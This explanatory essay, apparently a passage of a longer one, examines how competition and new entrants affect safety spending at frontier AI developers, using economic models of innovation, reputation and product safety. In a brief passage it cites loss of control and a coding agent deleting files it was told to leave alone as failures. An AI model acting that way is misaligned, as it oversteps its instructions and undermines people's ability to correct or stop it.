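# Does competition from new entrants raise or lower safety investment at leading AI firms?

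## What the question means and how it could be answered

Companies that build advanced AI models spend money on making them safer, and sometimes hold a model back because they think it is too risky to release. They also compete with one another, and new companies keep joining them. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how this competition affects safety at the leading companies. Some expect those companies to cut corners, while others expect them to work harder on safety, as they would on any other quality that customers want.

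A frontier firm is one whose best product is the most advanced in its industry or close to it. An incumbent is already established among the leaders, and a challenger is a firm that enters the market or catches up. The distinction matters because the same pressure can have opposite effects on incumbents and challengers.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the AI frontier at the end of 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Other American developers include xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. China has dozens of challengers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba and ByteDance. Many of them publish open-weight models, which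 anyone can download and run. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best of these, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level the leading closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### Safety investment and caution

Safety investment here means the money, staff and computing power a firm devotes to making its product less likely to cause harm. Caution means accepting delay, restricted release or lost sales to reduce risk. A firm can increase one while reducing the other, although people often treat them as the same.

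Anthropic did something close to this in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's earlier safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment, partly because an executive saw no sense in binding one company while its competitors continued, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. The new policy also provides for a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review, all of which take staff and money. So the company took on more safety work while giving itself more freedom to continue development and deployment.

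Competition can easily produce this combination. A firm that waits can lose customers to a rival, but the rival does not make safety research more expensive. Some of that research also improves the product. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it later became a standard part of making chatbots useful. The same review finds no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research, so a firm's "safety budget" is hard to define, let alone compare with another firm's.

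### Four things called competition

"More competition" can mean at least four different changes in a market:

- **More rivals.** The number of firms selling a product goes up.
- **More similar products.** Customers find it easier to replace one firm's product with another's.
- **A closer follower.** The leader's head start over the next firm shrinks.
- **A larger prize for being first.** The firm that arrives before its rivals gains more extra profit or power.

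An entrant can change one of these without changing the others. When the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan began to release its own AI models, the number of developers rose by one. If those models had been far behind the best, the leaders' lead would not have changed. A strong open-weight model shortens that lead, and because it is cheap to use, it may also turn AI models into a commodity. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe that prospect as potentially disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins. The length of the lead also depends on how it is measured. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, about twice the general gap that Raschka found in December.

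The prize for being first can grow without new entrants when firms come to believe that a model good enough to do AI research will help its owner build the next one faster. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's public share offering document, Mowshowitz (2026) takes this use of models to be the company's core business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

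The distinction matters because economic models give different answers for different kinds of competition. *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) models firms that first choose how much effort to put into safety and then how much to produce. In this model, more firms always means less safety effort from each, but as products become more similar, effort first falls and then rises. This is because a safer product benefits its maker in two ways. It reduces the cost of each unit sold, mainly because fewer accidents lead to fewer claims, and this gain shrinks as closer substitutes reduce the firm's sales. It also takes sales from rivals, and this gain grows as customers find switching easier. *Innovation and Competitive Pressure* (Vives, 2008) finds a similar split for research that cuts production costs. More firms tend to reduce spending per firm, while closer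 substitutes raise it as long as average demand for each product does not shrink.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds the same pattern for companies that build their services on a single supplier's AI model. Under the paper's formula, when products are halfway between unrelated and identical, going from two companies to five cuts the profit that each gains from a given reduction in accident costs by about a third. With only two companies, the gain is smallest when the products are about two-thirds of the way to identical, and making them almost identical raises it by only about 5%. But the competitors in this model are customers of a single AI developer, so it cannot directly show what Anthropic would do when Moonshot catches up.

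### What buyers can see, and who gets hurt

Visible safety is safety buyers can judge before they buy or soon afterwards. A diner who falls ill the same night has a fair idea which restaurant to avoid. Hidden safety is safety buyers cannot judge. A smoker who develops lung disease after thirty years cannot tell whether another brand would have done less damage. External harm falls on people other than the firm and its customers, and the firm does not pay for it. If a tanker spills petrol on its way to a filling station, the people living beside the road suffer, and any damage the firm does not pay for is external.

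AI products involve all three. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking will soon find out. The agency is much less likely to know whether the model's developer tested it properly for rare and serious failures. Someone who uses a model to make fake intimate images of a stranger harms a person who did not buy the product.

In the textbook theory of product safety, competition has no effect on safety if buyers know how much harm to expect from a product or the law makes the firm compensate them in full. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) sets out the reasoning. Let c(x) be the cost of making one unit at safety level x, and h(x) the harm its user can expect. Buyers who know h(x) will pay h(x) less for the product, and a firm that must compensate them in full bears h(x) directly. Either way, the firm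 earns most by choosing the x that minimizes c(x) + h(x), and that choice does not depend on the number of competitors. Suppose a guard on a machine costs $3 and prevents $5 of expected harm. A monopolist and a firm with ten rivals would both fit the guard, because buyers will pay $5 more for a machine that has it.

That result depends on strong assumptions. If buyers cannot observe safety and the law does not make the firm pay for harm, the firm spends nothing on safety, and sensible buyers expect none. The result also depends on safety adding a fixed amount to the cost of each unit. Much AI safety research does not fit this assumption, because a finding costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do. A firm with fewer sales must spread that cost over fewer customers, which is one way the number of rivals can affect safety investment.

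Inspectors, testers and insurers can make hidden safety visible by telling buyers what they could not find out for themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a young market in insurance for AI products, which includes start-ups such as Armilla AI and older companies such as Munich Re. An insurer that agrees to cover a product is in effect vouching for its quality, but according to the paper it is too early to know whether this makes developers more careful.

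### Why firms may spend too little

Most arguments for regulating AI start from the idea that markets lead firms to spend too little on precautions that mostly benefit other people, because a firm weighs the cost of a precaution against only its own gain. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) argues that private actors have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are difficult to trace to their source. Courts could in principle make the firm pay for such harms, but it is not yet clear how existing law will divide responsibility for an AI accident among the developer, the company that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the user.

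Anthropic's share offering shows the gap between risks to investors and risks to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. The law requires a prospectus to warn people who buy the shares, but it doesn't require a similar document for the public.

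This argument gives a reason to think that safety spending is too low, but not a reason to expect a new entrant to raise or lower it. Suppose a precaution would cost a firm $1 million and spare strangers $10 million of harm for which they cannot sue. A monopolist that cares only about profit won't take the precaution, and if a second such firm enters, neither will. Spending is too low both before and after entry, and entry doesn't change what the first firm does. Daughety and Reinganum's 2005 model supports this view. When they add victims who are not customers, safety effort still responds in much the same way to the number of firms and the similarity of their products. In some cases, they even find that firms spend too much on safety, because each firm values the sales it takes from the others while society gains nothing from the transfer.

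### The rival answers

Many people who worry about an AI race believe that competition makes firms cut corners on safety. Bengio and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful one. Lower profits also leave less money for work that brings in no revenue. The pressure is stronger in models where firms race to be first, because the careful firm may lose everything rather than a few months' sales.

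On the opposite view, safety is something firms sell. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* suggests that a reputation for safe development probably helps a company attract customers and talented staff. A challenger then gives customers an alternative after an accident, which a monopolist's customers lack. Tsoy finds that competing companies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. Tsoy's paper covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks, where the argument is weakest because customers cannot learn from repeated experience which developer is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

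Others think the answer depends on a firm's position and on what buyers can see. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) models an incumbent with a reputation to lose and an entrant with less at stake. Meeting a strict safety standard lowers the incumbent's performance, so the entrant, which can meet a looser one, needs less data to overtake it. That would make challengers less careful than incumbents, at least at first. The model leaves open whether the incumbent then relaxes its own standard or advertises it. In *Competition, product safety, and product liability*, Chen and Hua (2015) study markets where firms make safe products to protect their reputations. When products become more alike, prices fall and a good reputation is worth less. Adding competitors has a mixed effect because it reduces both the value of a good reputation and the savings from neglecting safety. Chen and Hua conclude that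 the relationship depends "on how competition is measured". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) acknowledges that competition can push developers towards risk but argues that it does not always do so, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The ideal test would compare safety investment at two identical leading AI firms, only one of which faced new entrants. Nobody can run that test, so the evidence has to come from several imperfect substitutes.

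Economists have studied competition and innovation across many industries, and some report an inverted U, in which investment rises and then falls as competition increases. This is the largest body of data on how firms respond to rivals, but it mostly concerns patents and research spending, and a firm can respond to a rival by increasing research without investing more in safety. Formal models address safety directly and make each step of the reasoning clear, but they cannot establish whether their assumptions hold. Tsoy's model, for instance, assumes that all the competing companies are alike and that AI does not allow any of them to drive the others out of business.

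Laboratory experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, such as the number of players or the size of the prize, so they can tell what caused any change in behaviour. But the stakes are small, and a volunteer who gambles recklessly in a game may behave differently when running a company with shareholders and lawyers.

Studies of reforms come closer to real life. When a government exposes some hospitals or banks to more competition, researchers can compare them with others that the reform did not reach, and can count deaths or failed loans instead of patents. This is the best evidence on cause and effect outside the laboratory. But hospitals and banks do not race to a new technology, so this evidence has little bearing on the effect of a prize for being first. The histories of drug, car and aircraft makers include such races, with real incumbents, entrants and deaths. Regulation,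 technology and competition often changed together in these industries, though, so it is hard to tell how much of the result was due to competition.

The only direct evidence is the conduct of a handful of AI companies over a few years. While challengers were catching up in those years, the companies' models, their revenue, public opinion and the law all changed too. A company that loosens a safety rule and blames its rivals may be giving the real reason or an excuse. Outside groups publish safety ratings that help compare firms, but a rating alone cannot show what a firm would have done if its challengers had stayed further behind.

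## What studies of competition and innovation found

Economists have argued since the 1940s about whether competition makes firms innovate more, a dispute that Equitable Growth's *Killer acquisitions lead to decreased innovation and competition* calls the Schumpeter-Arrow debate. Joseph Schumpeter argued that firms with market power innovate more, because high profits pay for research and the hope of keeping such profits makes research worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist's new product partly displaces profit it already earns. Suppose a company makes $10 million a year from an old drug, and a better one would make $15 million. The better drug is worth an extra $5 million a year to that company, but up to $15 million to an outsider with no old drug to replace. Economists call this the replacement effect. *Killer Acquisitions*, by Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, followed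 more than 35,000 drug projects and found signs of this effect. After one company bought another, it was less likely to develop the acquired projects that overlapped with its own.

### A model in which firms catch up and pull ahead

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) presents a model in which competition can encourage some firms to innovate and discourage others. It has become the standard model in this field.

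Each industry in the model has two firms selling the same product. Either the firms are level, or one is a step ahead and can make the product at lower cost. A leader earns a profit of p, and the firm behind it earns nothing. Two level firms earn (1 − D)p each, where D measures competition. At D = 0.5 they collude perfectly, and each earns half of what a leader would. At D = 1 they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. Competition in this model therefore means how hard two level firms undercut each other's prices, and the number of firms never changes.

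A firm that puts in research effort n pays n²/2 and advances an average of n steps per period. A laggard also copies the leader at a rate h, even if it does no research. The leader does no research because it would gain nothing from another step. The laggard would immediately learn the leader's previous technology, so the lead would still be one step.

Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so a firm adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the value of a step forward. For a level firm, that step raises profit from (1 − D)p to p, a gain of Dp. Fiercer competition makes being level less profitable and leaves the profit from leading unchanged, so the gain grows. If firms value future profits as highly as present ones, a level firm's effort is

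n₀ = √(h² + 2Dp) − h

This rises with D, which is the escape-competition effect: closely matched firms invest more when competition sharpens, because pulling ahead restores their profit.

A laggard that draws level gains a profit of (1 − D)p and the chance to take the lead later. Fiercer competition shrinks that profit, and it also means that the laggard will face a rival trying harder to pull ahead again. The laggard's effort is

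n₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2p) − h − n₀

This falls as D rises, which is the discouragement effect.

Over time, every industry alternates between the two states. While the firms are level, either can take the next step, so steps arrive at a rate of 2n₀. While one firm is behind, only that firm moves, at a rate of n₁ + h. The average innovation rate, which counts copying as innovation, is

4n₀(n₁ + h) / (2n₀ + n₁ + h)

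The table works this out for p = 1 and h = 0.4. (The leader's profit in the paper is always below 1, and lower the smaller each innovation is, but 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| Competition (D) | Level firm's effort (n₀) | Laggard's effort (n₁) | Average wait for a step while level | Average wait while one firm is behind | Innovation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.541 | 0.739 | 1.063 | 1.110 |
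| 0.75 | 0.888 | 0.429 | 0.563 | 1.206 | 1.130 |
| 1 | 1.070 | 0.348 | 0.467 | 1.337 | 1.109 |

As D increases, the innovation rate follows an inverted U, peaking at a D of about 0.70. A full cycle consists of one step by a level firm and one by a laggard, so the innovation rate is 2 divided by the sum of the two waits. When D goes from 0.5 to 0.75, the wait while level shortens by about 0.18 and the wait for the laggard lengthens by about 0.14, so the cycle gets shorter. When D goes from 0.75 to 1, the first wait shortens by only about 0.10 and the second lengthens by about 0.13, so the cycle gets longer. By then, level firms innovate so quickly that extra effort saves little time, and the industry spends most of its time waiting for a discouraged laggard.

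In this example, the industry's total is only about 2% higher at its peak than at either end of the range. Over the same range, the level firm's effort rises by 58% and the laggard's falls by 36%. Looking only at the total would miss these large and opposite effects of competition on firms in different positions.

The inverted U also depends on how easy it is to copy (h). With p = 1, the formulas give a curve that falls throughout if h is below about 0.19 and rises throughout if h is above about 0.66. Easy copying keeps firms level more of the time, so the escape-competition effect matters more.

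The economic model's least realistic assumption for AI is that a leader does no research. No leading AI company has stopped improving its AI models because it was ahead. The economic model is therefore a better guide to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google when they are closely matched, and to the challengers behind them, than to a company with a clear lead.

### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They grouped the companies into 17 industries, which gave them 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year. They measured innovation by counting the companies' American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's average profit margin, so an industry with a 5% margin scores 0.95.

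Patenting rose with competition up to a competition score of about 0.95, the middle of the sample, and then fell. The preferred estimates imply that an industry with a margin of either 10% or 1% produces about a third fewer weighted patents than one at the peak.

A firm that invents something valuable can charge more for it, so innovation can raise profit margins and make an industry look less competitive than it is. To get around this, the researchers used changes in competition that came from government decisions: the privatisations of the Thatcher years, the European Union's single market programme and interventions by Britain's competition authority. They still found an inverted U. Two other predictions of the model also held. Gaps between firms were wider in more competitive industries, and the inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were closely matched.

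The result was weaker for research spending, which is closer to safety investment than patents are. The curve had the same shape, but many British firms did not report their research spending before 1990, and in the smaller sample the result was not statistically significant.

### How incumbents respond to entrants

The 2005 model has two permanent rivals and no entrants. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) studied what incumbents do when a technologically advanced firm might enter. An incumbent close to the frontier can survive by innovating, so the threat makes it try harder, which is called the escape-entry effect. An incumbent far behind will probably lose whatever it does, so the threat makes research less attractive.

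To test this, Aghion and colleagues followed 5,161 domestic establishments, such as factories, in 180 British industries from 1987 to 1993. They measured entry as the share of an industry's workers employed at sites opened that year by foreign firms new to that industry in Britain. They chose foreign firms because international companies are more likely to use the best technology. They measured each industry's distance to the frontier by comparing its output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States.

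Foreign firms choose where to enter, and they may avoid industries where British firms are about to improve. A simple comparison would then understate how much entry spurs incumbents to improve. The researchers therefore relied on two sets of reforms that made entry easier in some industries than in others. One set was the European single market programme, and the other was British privatisations and rulings on mergers and monopolies. Each set gave similar results when used alone.

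The effects were large. Average productivity growth at these establishments was only about 1% a year. An extra half a percentage point of foreign entry changed the incumbents' later growth by:

- **near the frontier:** an increase of 2 percentage points;
- **at the middle distance:** an increase of 0.7 points;
- **far from the frontier:** a decrease of 0.6 points.

Patents showed the same pattern as productivity in a separate sample of 174 listed firms, which suggests that incumbents near the frontier were inventing more and not just copying the newcomers. Learning from foreign firms does not explain the results well either, because the firms furthest behind gained the least even though they had the most to learn.

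Entry by domestic firms had no effect on incumbents' productivity growth or patents. New domestic plants were on average about a tenth the size of new foreign ones, and few brought advanced technology. This fits the theory, in which an entrant behind the frontier poses little threat to an incumbent at the frontier. By the same logic, a new AI company would give OpenAI a strong reason to change its research if it nearly matched OpenAI, but little reason if its models were well behind the best.

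That comparison goes further beyond the data, because the study measured the distance between a whole British industry and its American counterpart, not between two companies. It also depends on the incumbent keeping its customers by innovating. If entrants could copy every advance within weeks and sell it for almost nothing, even a company at the frontier might see little point in spending more.

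### Is there really an inverted U?

Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, repeated the 2005 test on publicly traded manufacturers in the United States and found that patenting fell slightly as competition increased, with no inverted U. Hashmi used changes in exchange rates to isolate the effect of competition. When the dollar rises, imports become cheaper, so American manufacturers face more competition for reasons that have little to do with their own research.

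The British and American results may be compatible. Hashmi changed the model to let a leader be more than one step ahead, and found that it could then produce either an inverted U or a steady decline. The decline appears when firms are less closely matched, because more of them are laggards whom competition discourages. The data supported this explanation, since firms in British industries were closer technologically than those in American industries. Hashmi also acknowledged that differences between the two datasets might partly explain why the results differed.

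Gelman (2025), in *Reanalysis of "Competition and Innovation"*, re-examined the original British data. The main curve in the 2005 paper is a quadratic, which cannot rise and then level off, so it might have shown a decline even if patenting had only stopped rising at high levels of competition. Gelman instead fitted two joined straight lines, each of which could slope up or down, and still found an inverted U. He estimated a probability of more than 99% that patenting rises with competition and then falls.

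But this result assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry. In a blog post, *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), Gelman writes that fitting a separate curve to each industry would not reveal the pattern, although there is too little data to estimate those curves well. Aghion and colleagues had reported that each of the four most innovative industries showed "part or all of an inverted-U". Part of an inverted U can be a simple rise or fall, so this is weaker support than it sounds.

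Gelman's doubts about the measurements are more serious. There are few observations at high levels of competition, so the falling part of the curve depends on how patents were counted in a couple of industries. Some of the counts are strange, with furniture makers having surprisingly many patents and electricity and gas companies going from none to a lot within a few years. The sample is odd too, because apart from the firms with large research budgets it includes only companies whose names begin with A to L. Gelman concludes that the pattern in the data is real but that we may learn little from it about competition and innovation in general.

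### Drug projects that suddenly fell behind

A firm's total patents or research budget can stay the same even when a new rival leads it to abandon one project and put the money into another. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh (2025) avoided this measurement problem in *Competition and Innovation Revisited* by following individual drug projects.

Since 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration has given "breakthrough therapy" designations to drugs for serious diseases when early trials suggest that they work much better than existing treatments. These drugs usually reach the market sooner, which puts rival drugs for the same disease at a disadvantage. Harvoni, a treatment for hepatitis C, received the designation in 2013. It cured more than 95% of patients in 12 weeks, while earlier treatments took 6 to 12 months and cured about 45%. After the designation, companies started more than 30 new projects for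 the disease, and over half of them used at least one of the same biological targets as Harvoni.

Garfinkel and Hammoudeh studied 12,038 drug projects that were in phase II trials, the first real test of whether a drug works in patients, between 2010 and 2021. They examined whether a designation for one drug changed the chance that its rivals would advance to phase III. They measured competition by the number of projects aimed at the same disease. A designation made rivals 50% more likely to advance than comparable projects that had not faced one when there were few projects for the disease, but 23% less likely when there were many.

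The 2005 model predicts this pattern. In the worked example, a level firm that falls behind can start copying. At D = 0.5, it then moves forward about 39% faster than before (a rate of 0.94 instead of 0.68). At D = 1, the loss of incentive outweighs the help from copying, and it moves about 30% slower. The theory predicts these directions, but the similar sizes are a coincidence because p and h were chosen for convenience.

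Distance to the frontier mattered here as well. Rival projects that already used one of the winning drug's technologies, and so were closer to the new frontier, became more likely to advance after a designation in both crowded and uncrowded fields. In crowded fields, projects that shared no technology with the winner became about 35% less likely to advance.

Almost none of this was visible in company-wide accounts. After a designation, rival companies' research spending did not change measurably, and their patenting changed little. When a designation came in a crowded field that was important to a company, the company became more likely to start new projects, especially in less competitive areas. Similarly, Google could move staff from another product to its AI models without changing its total research budget. A company could also move money from testing for rare disasters to fixing everyday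 errors without changing its total safety budget.

The study is stronger evidence on how firms react when they fall behind than on what happens when more competitors arrive, because the designations do not change how many projects compete for a disease. Crowded fields may also differ from uncrowded ones in other ways. Cancer, for instance, accounts for nearly half of all designations, although the results hold without it.

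### A firm's position matters more than the curve

There is no good reason to expect every industry to follow the same curve. Garfinkel and Hammoudeh list recent studies that found competition increased innovation and others that found it reduced it. The more dependable finding is that firms close to the best technology tend to respond to a strong rival by doing more research, while firms with little hope of catching up tend to do less. The effects of foreign entry in Britain and the reactions of drug developers both support this finding, which also helps explain why Hashmi's American results differ from the British ones.

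For AI, this suggests that a challenger approaching the frontier would push the leading companies to do more research, while companies further back might give up or turn to another part of the market. Total research across the industry could rise or fall.

None of these studies measures safety. A patent on a better brake counts as much as a patent on a faster engine if later patents cite both equally often. A drug project that reaches phase III sooner counts as more innovative whether its developer was efficient or careless. An AI company that responds to a challenger by doing more research might hire more safety researchers or move its existing ones to capabilities work. Its choice depends partly on whether safer models would help it win customers from the challenger.

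## When competition for customers rewards safety

The escape-competition effect can apply to safety as well as to innovation if a safer product raises profit in the way a cheaper or more capable one does. That takes three conditions:

- Buyers can see the safety. Otherwise a safer product wins no customers and supports no higher price.
- The firm keeps the gain. It won't if rivals copy the improvement at once, or if most of the benefit goes to people who pay the firm nothing.
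- Safety does not cost the firm its place in a race. If extra testing lets a rival arrive first, the firm may lose more than customers would ever pay for safety.

Competition for customers is most likely to reward safety work that makes a model more reliable for businesses. A company that wants a model to answer its customers' questions can test the model on past cases before signing a contract, and will soon hear about bad answers afterward. A developer whose model gives fewer bad answers can charge more until its rivals catch up. Because a more reliable model is also a better product, this work seldom puts the developer at a disadvantage.

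Safeguards against misuse are harder to sell because they often protect people who aren't customers, such as a fraudster's intended victims. They may even lose the developer sales, because a cautious model also refuses some harmless requests, and a challenger with looser safeguards can take that business. Lawsuits, fines and bad publicity give the developer a reason to care about the victims that competition alone does not provide.

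Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, fails all three tests. Buyers cannot check for it in advance, and after a catastrophe they might have no chance to switch suppliers. The developer would bear only a small part of the harm. The precautions that might help most, such as long testing or a pause, also take time. Competition can reward work on preventing smaller failures of control, such as making agents follow instructions, because a business will notice if a coding agent deletes files it was told to leave alone. It is uncertain how much of that work would help prevent a catastrophe.

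### Sharing a pool of profit

In a hypothetical market where all three conditions hold, several AI developers split a fixed profit pool of 100 in proportion to their safety spending. A firm that accounts for 30% of that spending receives 30 and pays for its safety work out of that.

If one firm spends s and all the firms together spend S, an extra unit of spending brings that firm 100(S − s)/S². It keeps adding to its spending until this equals 1, the cost of the extra unit. With n identical firms, S is ns, and each firm spends

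s = 100(n − 1)/n²

A single firm receives the whole pool anyway, so it spends nothing. (A real monopolist would have some reason to spend, because buyers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous.)

The right-hand side of the table changes one assumption. Each new firm now also pushes down prices, which shrinks the pool by a fifth.

| Firms | Fixed pool: spending per firm | Fixed pool: total spending | Size of shrinking pool | Shrinking pool: spending per firm | Shrinking pool: total spending |
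|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 64 | 14.2 | 42.7 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 75 | 51.2 | 9.6 | 38.4 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 41 | 6.6 | 32.8 |

When firms compete for a fixed pool of customers, the first challenger makes the incumbent start spending on safety, and each later one makes it spend a little less. The industry's total safety spending keeps rising because there are more firms. That total is a reasonable guide if firms share their safety findings, but spending per firm matters more if one careless firm could cause a disaster by itself.

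If the pool of industry profit shrinks as firms enter, total spending rises until there are three firms, then falls. In general, when a market grows from n firms to n + 1, total spending rises only if the pool shrinks by less than 1/n². A third firm can reduce industry profit by up to a quarter before total spending falls, but a fifth can reduce it by only a sixteenth. Where a regulator fixes prices, as in some hospital systems, entry should shrink the pool less.

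The example also shows that safety spending depends on whether customers can see safety. If market shares depended on the square root of safety spending, so that customers responded to it less strongly, every spending figure in the table would halve. If customers could not see safety at all, no firm would spend anything on it, however many rivals it had.

A weak challenger has less effect than a strong one. If two firms compete for a fixed pool and the challenger keeps only half of what it wins because it has to offer discounts, the challenger spends 11.1 and the incumbent 22.2, instead of 25 each.

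### Why hidden safety depends on profit

Customers cannot reward a firm for safety they don't observe, but they can leave when they learn that it has neglected safety. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models when the threat of losing customers is enough to stop a firm from cheating on quality. In the model, buyers discover a product's quality only after buying it and then tell every other buyer, so a firm that cheats can never again sell anything as high quality. At the perfectly competitive price, which only just covers costs, firms always cheat because they would have earned no profit on the sales they lose. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for promises of quality. Firms therefore supply high quality only if the price is far enough above cost that they would lose more in future profits than they would gain by cheating.

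Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out what buyers must pay above cost. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the price as

p = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)]

Here c(q) is the cost of the promised quality, c(q₀) is the cost of the lowest quality the firm could supply, and r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to discover the true quality. The profit needed to keep a firm honest is therefore r times what it would save by cheating. The paper mentions that buyers may fail to judge safety features even after purchase, which has the same effect as a higher r.

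Suppose an AI developer could save $40 million a year by dropping a safeguard, and the annual interest rate is 5%. If customers would notice within a year, a profit of $2 million a year is enough to make keeping the safeguard worthwhile. If they would take ten years to notice, interest over that period compounds to about 63%, and the developer needs a profit of about $25 million a year. Now suppose that new entrants cut its annual profit from $30 million to $20 million. The fear of losing customers would still be enough reason to keep a safeguard they would miss within a year, but no longer enough to keep one they would take ten years to miss.

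New entrants do not always eliminate this profit. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer has no reputation, so at first it must sell good products at the price of the worst ones. Its later profits only make up for that early loss, so the price can stay above cost even though any firm can enter. Klein and Leffler suggest that firms compete by spending on brands and other assets they could not resell, which uses up the extra profit without lowering the price.

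Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, objects that the prospect of future profits sustains quality only if firms cannot win customers by cutting prices. A firm that cheats on quality saves the same production cost whatever price it charges today. A firm could therefore offer a discount for one period and still be trusted to maintain quality, because it would have future profits to protect. If the discount wins enough customers permanently, every firm has a reason to offer one, and the high price that supported quality cannot last. Kranton concludes that industry associations and limits on entry may sometimes raise quality. The objection is relevant to AI because many companies can run the same open-weight model and compete on price.

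Rivals can also make a firm care more about its reputation. In Hörner (2002), *Reputation and Competition*, competition gives disappointed customers somewhere else to go, and the threat of losing them makes good firms work harder. In Bar-Isaac (2004), *Imperfect competition and commitment*, more rivals make a bad reputation more damaging but also reduce the profit from a good one.

In examples calculated from Bar-Isaac's formulas, a first competitor makes care slightly easier to sustain at most, and many competitors make it much harder. Suppose that rival products differ only in quality, that a careless product is 60% as good as a careful one, and that care adds a cost per unit equal to a fifth of the highest price anyone would pay. A firm without rivals stays careful if it values a dollar of next year's profit at 56 cents or more today. This threshold falls to 54 cents with one rival, then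 rises to 57 cents with two, 62 cents with three and 84 cents with ten. If the products are only halfway to being identical, even the first rival makes almost no difference.

### A developer and its business customers

The competing firms in Tsoy's model, which all build services on one provider's AI, can see the effects of the safety they pay for. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add safety training of its own before deciding how much to sell. Its cost per unit is

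a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of safety data the provider uses and k is the amount the firm adds. The term with b is the accident cost that more training can reduce, and β sets how quickly it falls. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data is less useful for a particular task than the firm's own.

Each firm has a target level of safety and adds whatever the provider has not supplied. Because firms also want to win sales from one another, these targets are higher than is best for the industry as a whole. If products are halfway between unrelated and identical and there are two firms, a cut in accident costs is worth a third more to the firm that makes it than to the industry. With five firms, it is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry.

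Each firm still spends less on safety when the number of firms rises from two to five. The increase reduces a firm's own gain from safety by about a third and the industry's gain by about 60%, so the firm's spending becomes more excessive for the industry even as it falls. Spending that is too much for the industry can still be too little for the public. Tsoy also uses a measure of welfare that includes consumers' gains from the products but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. By that measure, with products halfway to identical, firms aim for too much safety only when there are at least eight of them.

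The provider's safety work helps every firm at once, so more customers give it more reason to invest. But it has to bargain for its reward and receives only part of the value it creates. If it gets half of that value, charges a subscription and has ρ = 0.5, it uses about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the firms are still adding their own training.

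Stronger competition among the firms can therefore lower or raise safety. As the number of firms grows, each firm's target falls and the finished product becomes less safe. Eventually the provider has so many customers that it exceeds their targets by itself, and safety rises again. Greater similarity between products first lowers the firms' targets and then raises them, but it always reduces investment by a provider that charges per use.

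Tsoy also sketches a case in which customers could switch to a new provider or an open-weight model. This lets them bargain for lower fees, but the existing provider invests as much in safety as before, because its customers value an extra unit of safety just as much. By this reasoning, a challenger such as Moonshot would reduce OpenAI's profit on each business customer without reducing the safety work those customers pay for. Customers that switched to an open-weight model would generally end up with less safety, because they would lose the benefit of the provider's extra training.

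The reputation models reach the opposite conclusion because in them lower profit gives a firm less reason to keep its promises. The provider in Tsoy's model doesn't need that reason, because its customers know how much safety they are getting when they negotiate the fee. That assumption is plausible when the risk is bad advice to travellers. But Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the result has no bearing on whether a challenger would make a leading developer more or less careful about loss of control.

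### Challengers with less to lose

*Safety vs. Performance* gives two reasons why challengers may face weaker demands for safety than incumbents: some laws put more duties on developers that use the most computing power, and a model with more users is more likely to have its failures exposed.

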